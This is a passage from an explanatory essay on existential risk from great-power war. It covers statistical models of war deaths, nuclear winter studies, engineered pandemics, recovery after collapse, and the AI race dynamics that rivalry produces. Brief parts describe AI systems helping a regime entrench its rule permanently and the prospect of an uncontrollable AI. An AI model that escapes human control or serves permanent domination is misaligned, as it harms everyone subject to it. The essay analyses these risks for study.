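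A ceasefire would remove that danger but might create another, because it would free Russian troops for use elsewhere. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, warned in November 2025 that Putin was preparing for a "big war" in Europe within five years. Zelensky has an interest in keeping European countries alarmed, but several of them share his worry about the Baltic states, which belong to NATO and border Russia. If Russia attacked one, NATO's other members would have to decide whether to honour their promise to treat it as an attack on them all. If Britain and France fought Russia without the United States, it would be a great-power war by the Security Council definition but would fall outside Clare's forecast.

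China and India have the most obvious dispute, over a long Himalayan border that they have never agreed on. By one count, 88% of the wars between 1816 and 1980 began between neighbours. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in 2020, mainly with clubs and stones because earlier agreements forbid firearms near the border. Twenty Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese soldiers died. In October 2024 the governments agreed on how to patrol the disputed areas, and relations improved in 2025. A war between India and Pakistan could still draw China in. When those two fought for four days in May 2025, Pakistan flew Chinese-made fighters.

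The border dispute between China and India has the best record of staying limited under pressure. Both governments kept the 2020 clash from escalating to gunfire, and the terrain makes a large campaign difficult. A short mountain war that killed 1,000 soldiers would still count as a great-power war in the forecasts, although it would endanger humanity far less than a war over Taiwan or the Baltic states.

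## Could a great-power war kill everyone?

The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, so any estimate of the chance that a war would kill everyone has to go far beyond the evidence. Some researchers extend the pattern of past wars to much larger ones, and others ask what particular weapons could do. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than a billion, mostly because they disagree about what would happen once a war became enormous.

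### A few wars cause most of the deaths

The Correlates of War data contain 95 wars between states since 1816. According to 80,000 Hours, the median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but the average was 334,000, because the Second World War alone killed nearly 17 million. That is more than half of all battle deaths in the data. Without that war, the average would fall to about 160,000.

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described the heavy tail in war deaths, meaning that a few wars are far deadlier than most. The Second World War was about 2,000 times as deadly as the median war, whereas the tallest person on record was less than twice the average height. The scale of both world wars surprised even the leaders who started them.

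The simplest curve with a heavy tail is a power law. Each time the size of a war rises tenfold, the share of wars that reach that size falls by the same factor:

share of wars with at least x deaths = C × x^(−a)

C is a constant, and the exponent a determines how quickly large wars become rare. If a is 0.5, a war ten times larger is 10^0.5 times rarer, or about three times. Richardson found roughly this factor in his data. Suppose every war kills at least 1,000 soldiers, the usual threshold for counting a conflict as a war. Then one war in ten would kill at least 100,000, and one in a hundred would kill at least 10 million. In the real data, one war out of 95 killed that many.

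On this curve, wars ten times as deadly are about a third as common, so they cause about three times as many deaths in total. If that pattern continued without limit, the average death toll of a war would be infinite. But a war cannot kill more people than exist, so the curve must bend down at some point, and the dispute over extinction is largely about where that point is.

### Extending the curve to eight billion deaths

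Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to the Correlates of War data. On that curve, each new war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. The simple version of the power law above gives a similar answer. Eight billion deaths is eight million times the 1,000-death minimum, and the square root of eight million is about 2,800, so about one war in 2,800 would kill that many people.

Wars have started about once every two years, which makes 50 in a century. With Braumoeller's figure,

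chance of at least one extinction war = 1 − (1 − 1/3,300)^50 ≈ 1.5%

The answer depends heavily on the exponent. Stephen Clare and Rani Martin reviewed six papers and a book that had fitted power laws to battle deaths, and the exponents in those works were equivalent to values of a between 0.35 and 0.74. If one war in 95 is as large as the Second World War, those values imply that the chance of a given war causing eight billion battle deaths is between one in 9,000 and one in 800. Over 50 wars, the chance of at least one that large is between 0.6% and 6%.

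The 1.5% estimate may be too low, because the data count only soldiers and wars also kill civilians. If one civilian died for every soldier, four billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction. With an exponent of 0.5, a war half as large is about 1.4 times as likely, so the risk would rise to about 2%. The Second World War caused about four deaths in total for each battle death, and that ratio would raise the risk to 3%.

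Changes in weapons matter more than this correction, since many of the 95 wars took place in the nineteenth century. The Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870 may have killed a quarter of Paraguay's population. Its armies could not have gone on to kill people on other continents, whereas missiles can now reach any country within an hour.

There are also reasons to doubt that a war would kill everyone. An extinction-level war would kill more than 100 times as many people as the Second World War, or almost 500 times as many if only that war's battle deaths are counted. Clare finds it hard to imagine a war without weapons of mass destruction growing that large, because the logistics would be so complex and leaders would have strong reasons to stop first. In response to Clare's earlier work, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours similarly objected that a war would be unlikely to continue after killing 90% of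 the population. Even a war that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people alive, many of them far from any target.

Clare now thinks 1.5% is too high, but he also thinks Braumoeller's work makes it hard to rule out an extinction-level war.

### What if the curve bends?

Only two of the works that Clare and Martin reviewed had tested any curve other than a power law, and both found that other curves also fitted the data. One alternative is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of a war's size follows a bell curve. A lognormal with the same median and average as the real wars would give a chance of eight billion battle deaths of about one in five million per war, more than a thousand times lower than Braumoeller's figure.

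We can't tell from past wars which curve is right. Even if this lognormal were correct, a set of 95 wars would have about a one in five chance of including one as large as the Second World War. The two curves imply similar probabilities for wars of the sizes seen so far, but very different probabilities for much larger ones.

The political scientists Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky argued that enormous wars are rarer than a power law predicts. They reasoned that as a war draws in more of the population, the public puts more pressure on the government to end it, and the fighting becomes too complicated to manage. Clare and Martin were not fully convinced, because neither constraint would do much to stop a nuclear war that lasted only a few hours. They also concluded that technology probably limited the size of wars in the nineteenth century, but that there is no strong reason to expect such a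 limit now.

In 2022 Clare put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1%, which Vasco Grilo thought was far too high. Grilo calculated the number of soldiers killed each year from 1816 to 2014 as a share of the world's population, and kept only the worst tenth of those years. He preferred annual shares because people keep having children during a long war; the world's population grew by almost 5% during the Second World War.

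Grilo then fitted 111 kinds of curve to these years, assuming that soldiers made up half of the dead. The hundred best-fitting curves gave a median extinction risk of about 6 × 10^−14 a year, or one chance in 16 trillion. A power law gave 0.012% a year, almost exactly the yearly risk implied by Clare's estimate, so the switch to annual shares made hardly any difference. Grilo's median is far lower than Clare's estimate because many of the other curves fall so steeply that extinction becomes practically impossible.

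Clare accepted that his figure had been too high, because he had not allowed for the chance that a power law was the wrong model. But he thought Grilo had overcorrected. Globalisation and new weapons had made larger wars possible by 1939, and technology has since changed what is possible again, so a curve based on all wars since 1816 probably understates the danger. Clare also found it hard to believe that a world with more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and growing military interest in AI would destroy itself only once in 15 trillion years.

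Grilo replied that people have poor intuitions about very small probabilities. He also argued that the means of destruction have not grown steadily. By one estimate, the area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962. He meant his figure as a starting point to adjust for evidence about modern weapons, though he thought only extraordinary evidence could raise it very far.

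In the discussion, Ryan Greenblatt objected to Grilo's use of the median. Suppose ten curves fit the data equally well and are equally likely to be right. If nine make extinction impossible and the tenth gives it a 1% chance, the overall chance of extinction is 0.1%, but the median is zero. Averaging Grilo's hundred curves gives an extinction risk of 0.13% a year, or about 12% a century, far above even Clare's original estimate.

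Greenblatt's arithmetic is right, but the curves don't all deserve equal weight, because some have implausible implications. Grilo found that for the yearly risk to be as high as Clare's estimate implied, a war that killed a tenth of humanity in a year would need about a 15% chance of going on to kill everyone. Clare found this argument compelling and said his estimate might be about ten times too high, which would bring it down to roughly 0.1% this century.

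Aaron Clauset, the statistician who tested whether the long peace could be luck, told Grilo that such calculations were "fun, but they are not science". The record of past wars is compatible with an extinction risk anywhere from negligible to several per cent. Narrowing that range requires looking at what weapons can do.

### Nuclear war

Nine countries have around 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, according to 80,000 Hours' 2024 profile of nuclear war. Russia and the United States own most of them. *Extinction of the human species* gives 5,889 for Russia and 5,244 for the United States, using a slightly older count. China had about 500 in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2020, and American defence analysts thought it might have more than 1,000 by 2030.

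The world has far fewer nuclear warheads than it did at the Cold War peak. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling thousands of retired warheads. The number that militaries could use has been rising since about 2017. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It ran until February 2026 and could not be extended beyond that.

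The explosions themselves would not come close to killing everyone. In one widely cited model of a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, 4,400 warheads hit cities and immediately kill 360 million people. Fallout would kill many more people near the explosions, especially those without shelter. Fallout that spreads around the world is probably less harmful, since the global fallout from weapons tests and the Chernobyl accident caused thousands of early deaths rather than billions.

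The main way a nuclear war might threaten the whole species is through nuclear winter, which would happen in several steps:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires merge into firestorms.
2. Hot air carries soot from the fires into the stratosphere. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere it can stay for years.
3. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the soot and lifts it even higher. The ground below becomes darker, colder and drier.
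4. Crops fail, and people starve in countries that took no part in the war.

As *Extinction of the human species* reports, Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that over two billion people could die in a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and over five billion in one between Russia and the United States. They combined climate, crop and fishery models to study six amounts of soot. The table shows three of those amounts, and its last column gives the number of people who would starve by the end of the second year.

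| War | Warheads on cities | Soot, in million tonnes | Immediate deaths | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Russia and the United States with its allies | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the worst case, the calories from the world's main crops would be about 90% lower three to four years after the war, and most countries would lose more than three-quarters of their people. Humanity would still not go extinct, because more than a billion of the model's 6.7 billion people would have enough to eat. Australia could largely feed itself on wheat, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, though both would probably have to deal with many refugees.

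The famine figures depend on how people behave as well as on the climate. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food. If people shared all food equally across the world, wasted none and ate the crops that now feed livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. That much cooperation seems unlikely just after a nuclear war. The model also leaves out things that would make the famine worse, such as ruined ports, contaminated soil and a lack of fuel.

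Other scientists dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. A team led by Reisner at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 small warheads, and found cooling of no more than 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. Alan Robock and Brian Toon, who also worked on the study by Xia and colleagues or its climate scenarios, had modelled the same war and found cooling of 1 to 2°C lasting three to ten years.

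Both groups have possible sources of bias. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors (Ruhl 2023), lists nine published papers on how much a nuclear war would cool the climate, and Robock or Toon co-wrote six of them. Critics say Robock and Toon want to keep people afraid of nuclear winter because the two believe this fear prevents war. The Los Alamos study had funding from the American departments of energy and defence, which have some interest in playing down the danger. A third group broadly agreed with Robock and Toon, but a Swedish group of doctors who oppose nuclear weapons funded its work.

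*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) traces this split to the 1980s. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker by ruining the climate. Edward Teller, who worked at another weapons laboratory, said there was too much uncertainty to know whether the climate would cool, though he did not directly deny that it would. Ross largely sides with the university scientists and thinks the laboratories should work with them. How a study is funded can be a reason to check its assumptions carefully, but it does not show which group is right.

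Large forest fires are a partial test of the nuclear winter models. Fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke high into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further, as the models predict. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot there, about 1/250 of the smallest amount that Xia and colleagues studied. They support the claim that soot can rise and stay up, but they can't show how much soot burning cities would produce.

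Congress asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the question. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did no new modelling and excluded fallout. It examined each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and found that uncertainty builds up from one step to the next. Scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about how modern cities would burn and how people would respond. The report concluded that nobody can precisely predict the consequences of any particular nuclear war.

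The review did suggest that some earlier studies had assumed wars that were too large. Many involved tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries have today. The committee's own largest scenario assumes that each country would hold back half of its stockpile, so it has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia and colleagues' worst case. According to Ross, most studies agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about whether that much soot would reach it. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

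Billions of deaths are therefore possible but far from certain, and extinction would require an outcome worse than the most pessimistic of these models predicts. 80,000 Hours estimates a 20% to 50% chance of some kind of nuclear war over the next century, and about a 0.01% chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in that time. Those two figures imply that only one nuclear war in 2,000 to 5,000 would be an existential catastrophe. Other estimates it cites for the chance of such a catastrophe range from 0.005% to 1%.

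Other plausible numbers give a much higher result. Luisa Rodriguez, whose work Ruhl cites, combined several forecasts and got a 0.38% chance per year of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, or about 32% over a century. Metaculus forecasters have put the chance of extinction at about 2% if at least 1,000 warheads explode. If half of such wars became that large, the chance of extinction from one over a century would be 32% × 50% × 2%, or about 0.3%. This is about thirty times the 80,000 Hours estimate, though few people answered the Metaculus question.

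### Biological weapons and weapons nobody has built

Biological weapons might be better able than nuclear weapons to kill everyone, because a disease can spread to people no army could reach. Past epidemics are a poor guide to how likely that is. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas may have killed 90% of the people already living there. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a natural disease is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, because it would have to reach almost everyone and kill nearly all of them.

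An engineered disease might not have the same limits. Its makers could try to combine a long period without symptoms, easy transmission and a very high death rate, a combination that natural selection does not favour. The review describes a scenario in which an infection spreads to most of humanity before anybody becomes ill. It also describes mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on creating them, because immune systems might not recognise them and predators might not eat them.

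No great power has used a weapon of this kind in a war, so there is no record to extrapolate from. States have built biological weapons, and the Soviet Union did so even after signing a treaty banning them. But a contagious weapon is hard to use because it could infect the attacker's own population. Clare suggests that a government facing catastrophic defeat might release one anyway in an attempt to win. An accidental release during a war might be at least as likely.

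With so little evidence, experts disagree widely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the chance of extinction from an engineered disease extremely low but did not rule it out. They assumed that a tenth of attacks that killed more than five billion people would eventually lead to extinction. That fraction is a guess, and their estimate is proportional to it. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at one in 30 this century, but his figure includes terrorism and laboratory accidents as well as war.

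Military AI raises a similar problem because it has hardly been used at the scale that matters. AI systems might direct large numbers of autonomous weapons, speed up the invention of other weapons, or make a war escalate faster than people could stop it. There may also be weapons nobody has thought of yet. Before the first nuclear test, many strategists and scientists were unsure whether the bomb would work or how dangerous it would be.

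Clare added these dangers together. He attributed half of the 0.01% nuclear risk to a major conflict, which gives 0.005%. He then assumed that biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war would each add about the same amount. The total is 0.025%, or one in 4,000 this century. Only the first of the five numbers rests on a separate estimate, and Clare thought the risk from biological weapons might be higher. In an earlier model, he had attributed almost all of a 1% to 2% risk to future weapons. If that model was even partly right, the sum may be far too low.

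### Why the estimates differ so much

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put questions about these risks to specialists in each danger and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. According to the 80,000 Hours nuclear profile, the superforecasters gave a 33% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 1,000 people by 2100, and the specialists gave 37%.

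The two groups agreed much less about extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.074%, and the median specialist at 0.55%. For engineered diseases, the figures were 0.01% and 1%.

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Braumoeller's curve | Extinction from any of 50 wars | At least 1.5% |
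| Grilo's median curve | Extinction from war in a century | 0.0000000006% |
| Clare's sum by weapon | Extinction from war this century | 0.025% |
| Clare's overall range | Extinction from war this century | 0.025% to 1% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.074% |
| Nuclear specialists | Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.55% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction from engineered disease by 2100 | 0.01% |
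| Biological specialists | Extinction from engineered disease by 2100 | 1% |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The tournament's figures for disease, for example, include terrorist attacks and peacetime accidents, so they should be higher than the risk from war alone. Grilo's figure doesn't account for modern weapons, so it should be lower than that risk.

Most of the disagreement is about what happens after a war begins. Estimates of the chance of a great-power war this century differ by a factor of about two, from Samotsvety's 23.5% to Clare's 45%. But if the chance of war is 45%, Clare's range for extinction implies that anywhere from one great-power war in 1,800 to one in 45 would kill everyone. Forecasters can check their judgement about whether wars will start, because wars start from time to time. But they have never seen a war kill even a tenth of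 the world's population within a few years, so they can't check their judgement about the steps from there to extinction.

Someone who finds estimates of 0.025% and 1% equally believable should treat the risk as about 0.5%, the average of the two, and nearly all of that comes from the higher figure. The low estimates would be reassuring only if there were good reason to reject the high ones. Statistics of past wars and models of nuclear winter don't provide such a reason for engineered diseases or future weapons. The evidence on nuclear war is better, and it suggests that even a very large exchange would probably leave many survivors.

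A war that kills many people but not everyone is also more likely than one that causes extinction. Clare thinks a war that kills 80 million to 800 million people is two to ten times as likely as one that kills 800 million to eight billion.

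## Could a war that humanity survives do lasting damage?

A war that killed hundreds of millions of people could still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never rebuilt civilisation, or rebuilt it in a permanently worse form. Both outcomes depend on what people would do in the centuries after the war, so knowing what weapons can do is not enough to judge either outcome.

### What would have to fail

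Rodriguez defines civilisational collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at once for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, clean water, electricity, transport, telecommunications and government. She asked whether the survivors would die out within a generation. In a second forum post, she asked whether their descendants would ever regain modern industry.

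Food would be one of the first problems. Rodriguez estimates that if half of humanity died, stored food and other supplies would last the survivors between several months and a year. If only a few hundred million people survived, they might have a decade or more to learn to feed themselves. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, but others would struggle without local knowledge. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the Inuit did.

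Rodriguez expects survivors to fight over supplies until their numbers fall to what the land can support. Sociologists have found that people mostly cooperate after disasters, but victims of an earthquake or a hurricane can usually expect outside help.

Humanity would go extinct only if every group of survivors died out. Rodriguez thinks 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the world. Suppose a war left eight million people in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all of them died out would be 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. She thinks the number of survivors would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not.

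That calculation depends heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others'. If a single cause, such as an engineered disease still in circulation, had a 5% chance of killing every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that the risk would be higher if the groups' chances of survival were linked. Her reasoning is therefore more reassuring about a nuclear war, which would spare some regions, than about a war fought with contagious weapons.

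### What past recoveries show

Cities and countries have recovered from destruction surprisingly fast. The atomic bomb damaged or destroyed about 90% of Hiroshima's buildings and killed around 140,000 people. Rodriguez says in Wiblin and Harris's *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021) that trains were running again on about the second day, and surviving homes had power within a month or so. The city's population recovered within a decade. Western Europe also rebuilt after 1945, with American Marshall Plan aid worth about $150 billion in today's money.

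These recoveries are weak evidence about how well the world would recover from a far larger war, because both relied on places that were still working. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and the other recovery could draw on the United States, whose economy had survived the war intact. 80,000 Hours suggests that rebuilding after a much larger war could cost tens of trillions of dollars, with fewer healthy economies to pay for it.

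Some earlier disasters did more lasting damage than others. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans but did little lasting harm to Europe's economic and technological development. The city of Rome declined in the fifth century and did not regain its ancient peak population until the 1930s. No known collapse has killed more than a fifth of humanity.

Slow population growth alone is unlikely to prevent a recovery. Rodriguez calculates that a population that lost 90% of its people could regain its old size in about a century if it grew as fast as the world did in the 1960s, or in about 240 years at a rate she considers plausible for farming societies. The Black Death suggests a slower pace. Even if it killed half of Europe, the population grew by an average of only 0.35% a year over the two centuries it took to recover. Tenfold growth at that rate would take about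 660 years, which is still short compared with how long humans have existed.

### Would the survivors industrialise again?

In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised his chapter on collapse, notes that this would leave 80 million survivors, about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, the survivors would have machines to copy, written knowledge and probably some engineers and chemists.

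Much of the knowledge would survive on paper. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. But people can lose practical skills even with examples in front of them. Europeans went many centuries without making concrete while Roman concrete buildings stood among them. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because with fewer pupils, there is less chance that one will match or surpass the teacher.

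Energy is a more serious obstacle. A Happier World warns that easily reached coal is disappearing, and that without it 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialise. Rodriguez replies that one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. This comparison shows that survivors could reach the coal, but without the mine's machinery they might not dig it as quickly. They could also use charcoal and water power. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on restarting civilisation, says they would have to develop along a different path from the first time.

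Other materials might be easier to find than before. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, points out that survivors could melt down already refined metal. They would have to restore long-distance trade to get some goods, such as natural rubber, which grows only in the tropics.

It is also unclear how likely industrialisation was in the first place. It began once, in Britain, and spread from there, although some historians think ancient Rome and China under the Song dynasty came close. Rodriguez's best guess is that a farming society would take about 10,000 years to industrialise. If Britain industrialised unusually early, the figure could be 90,000. She estimates that surviving knowledge, objects and institutions would make the process 3 to 90 times faster, so recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic 90,000-year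 figure.

Most of this speed-up comes from her assumption, which she calls very speculative, that surviving institutions and values would make progress five to ten times faster. Without it, her other assumptions imply that rebuilding would go between about 0.5 and 9 times as fast as the first time. At the low end, it would take nearly twice as long.

A slow recovery matters because something else might kill the survivors first. Rodriguez's results fit a simple race between two events. If recovery takes R years on average, and a natural catastrophe would end humanity after E years on average, then

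chance of recovering first = E / (E + R)

The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that E is at least 870,000 years. Even if recovery took 30,000 years, the chance of success would be 97%. The shorter record of our own species makes it almost certain only that E is more than 14,000 years. At 14,000 years the chance would be 32%, but that is the worst case the shorter record allows, and the true chance is probably much higher.

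However, a war could leave behind dangers that early humans never faced, such as weaponised diseases and unused bombs. If these dangers would end humanity after 20,000 years on average, a recovery that took 3,000 years would have an 87% chance of succeeding, but one that took 30,000 years would have only a 40% chance.

Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years in good conditions (range 3,400 to 8,500). He is less confident that the survivors would complete every stage, because the climate might no longer suit farming and industrialisation might not happen again. Rodriguez has also become somewhat more pessimistic. She wrote her analysis in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably wrong. Her main new concern was that extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands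 of years.

Recovery from a collapse is probably much more likely than not, but even a small chance of failure could matter. If war had a 1% chance of causing a collapse this century (an invented figure) and 3% of collapses were permanent, the risk of a permanent collapse from war would be 0.03%, slightly above the low end of Clare's range for extinction.

### How victors shape the peace

Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, thinks permanent collapse is unlikely. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he argues that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. That question also arises after a war that doesn't cause a collapse. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the world is, short of extinction or collapse.

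The Second World War shows how much a victory can change. Before it, most of the world was autocratic, and fascists ruled several of the most powerful countries. During the war and soon afterwards, the victors helped found the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and took permanent seats on the UN Security Council. According to the historian Johannes Morsink, quoted by 80,000 Hours, the drafters of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights made clear that it had grown out of the experience of the war.

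The years after a war can also settle how states handle a new technology. After the United States built the atomic bomb, governments seriously discussed a plan for the country to give its bombs to the United Nations, which would then have controlled the world's production of nuclear material. They did not adopt the plan, and an arms race followed. A different decision might have changed the next eight decades.

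But eighty years is short compared with humanity's possible future, and the arrangements victors make have usually faded. The same victory that helped democracy in Western Europe let the Soviet Union impose communist governments in the east. Those governments lasted about forty years, then fell in 1989 after a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declined to save them by force. Regimes have tended to weaken because rulers die, citizens resist, and rival countries show that people can live differently.

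### Could a victor entrench its rule for ever?

Advanced AI and digital surveillance might remove some of these limits. A government that could watch everyone could stop opposition before it spread, and one with AI systems to run its police and army would need less cooperation from its people. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession one of the main weaknesses of totalitarian rule. Longer human lives could delay that problem, and an AI ruler might never die. A regime that controlled the whole world would also have no foreign rivals.

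80,000 Hours worries that an authoritarian state or alliance that won a great-power war could use these tools to entrench itself worldwide. It thinks the outcome of a war this century could matter more than usual, because transformative AI might lock in whichever values were dominant when it arrived. Even a well-meaning victor could make a serious moral mistake permanent.

Permanence is hard to achieve, though. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has only about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.01% would give it a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 100,000. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep becoming more secure, just as a permanent peace requires the risk of war to keep falling. Its AI systems would also have to keep the same aims through many generations of technology.

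World domination would also be hard to achieve. A war destructive enough to defeat every rival might ruin the victor too, and a limited war would leave some rivals undefeated. The danger of domination is greatest if one side gains an overwhelming technological lead and can win without such destruction.

Clare cites the defeat of fascism as a reason not to assume that war always worsens humanity's trajectory. A war can discredit an aggressive ideology or prompt reforms that nobody would have accepted in peacetime. But the benefits that followed the Second World War depended on who won, and the institutions founded in the 1940s might have been very different after a German victory.

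This uncertainty complicates efforts to prevent war. In the 1930s, more British and American military spending might have made war more likely but also improved the chance of defeating Hitler. A country that cuts its forces today to reduce tension might make war less likely but increase the chance that a worse government wins if war comes anyway. That second effect matters more if the victor is likely to make its rule permanent.

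### Clare's overall estimate

Clare estimates a 0.025% to 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century. Somewhat smaller wars are more likely, but their long-term effects are less clear, so he supposes that the risk from trajectory changes is "roughly equal" to the risk from extinction. He therefore doubles the range, which gives an overall estimate of a 0.05% to 2% chance that a war this century seriously damages the long-term future.

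Little evidence supports the assumption that the two risks are equal, as Clare largely acknowledges. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a war on the scale of the Second World War, and that any trajectory change would come from such a war. For the two risks to match, between one in 400 and one in ten of these wars would have to do serious permanent damage. Nobody has shown that the true share is in that range.

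In earlier work, from 2022, Clare put the chance of one kind of lasting damage, permanent totalitarian rule, at one in 10,000 if a great-power war occurred. Multiplying that by his 45% chance of such a war gives 0.0045%, which is less than a fifth of the low end of his extinction range and about 1/200 of the high end. Milder forms of lasting damage would have to account for most of the difference.

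Milder damage should also count for less. If a war made the future permanently 10% worse, the loss would be a tenth of the loss from extinction, assuming the future would otherwise have been good. A 1% chance of such a change would be as bad as a 0.1% chance of extinction. Any chance that war permanently improves the future would reduce the expected loss further.

The assumption matters most if it is too low. Leaving out trajectory changes would only halve Clare's estimate, which is a small change given that the top of the range is forty times the bottom. If trajectory changes were ten times as likely as extinction, the total would be roughly 0.3% to 11%.

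## How does rivalry raise risk without a war, and why does it drive an AI race?

Great powers can endanger humanity without fighting each other, through the weapons they build and the agreements they fail to reach. Ord's estimate of how much great-power war adds to existential risk includes these effects, but Clare's estimates do not.

### Weapons built in peacetime

The world's nuclear arsenal grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, doubling roughly every five years. Some estimates of the peak are closer to 70,000. The United States and the Soviet Union built nearly all of these weapons without fighting each other, but the build-up meant a war between them could starve billions of people.

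Nuclear weapons were also dangerous in peacetime. In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling plane above the Spanish village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground, which scattered plutonium over the fields but did not cause a nuclear explosion.

Rivalry can undermine a treaty, as it did with biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores, and more than 60 people downwind died. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on infected meat. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak stayed local, but the same programme also worked on smallpox, which does.

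The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet programme who later moved to America, wrote that he had believed the Americans were still running theirs in secret. Because of this distrust, the American decision to stop did little to reassure the Soviets.

### Faster weapons, weaker agreements

In the Cold War cases, rivalry gave governments a reason to develop dangerous technology sooner and build more of it. It also made agreements to limit that technology harder to reach and to trust.

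Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* concludes that competition between states has historically sped up the development of new technologies and sometimes caused it. The report examines seven ways this could affect catastrophic risk, grouped into a higher chance of war, more accidents, and the spread of dangerous technology to more countries. Secrecy is part of the problem, because governments that fear their rivals build closed bureaucracies where outsiders have little chance to notice a mistake.

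Arms control agreements often fail over inspections. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why states so rarely control arms although building them costs so much. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but if it also exposes the state's defences, the state may prefer to pay for an arms race. The problem is worst when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. For example, a vat that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

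Tension does not always prevent cooperation. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958, the United States became one of its main supporters in the 1960s, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Clare raises the counterpoint that tension can even help by speeding up work on defences and leading governments to try different policies.

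Whether the world is safer when countries adopt different policies depends on the danger. Suppose two governments each have a 10% chance of choosing a disastrous policy. If one copies the other, there is a 10% chance that both fail. If they choose independently, the chance that both fail drops to 1%, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 19%. Independent choices are therefore valuable in a pandemic, because a country that responds well can help the others recover. They are worse if a single failure can harm everyone, as the release of an engineered disease or an uncontrollable AI might.

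Founders Pledge is very uncertain about how large these effects are and, in some cases, whether they raise or lower the risk, but it expects stronger competition to increase catastrophic risk in most of the ways it examined. That seems right for technologies that one careless state could use to harm the whole world, and many researchers think advanced AI will be one of them.

### A race between two teams

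An AI race is a competition to develop advanced AI first, which gives each side a reason to trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of one. Each team has a capability that is equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

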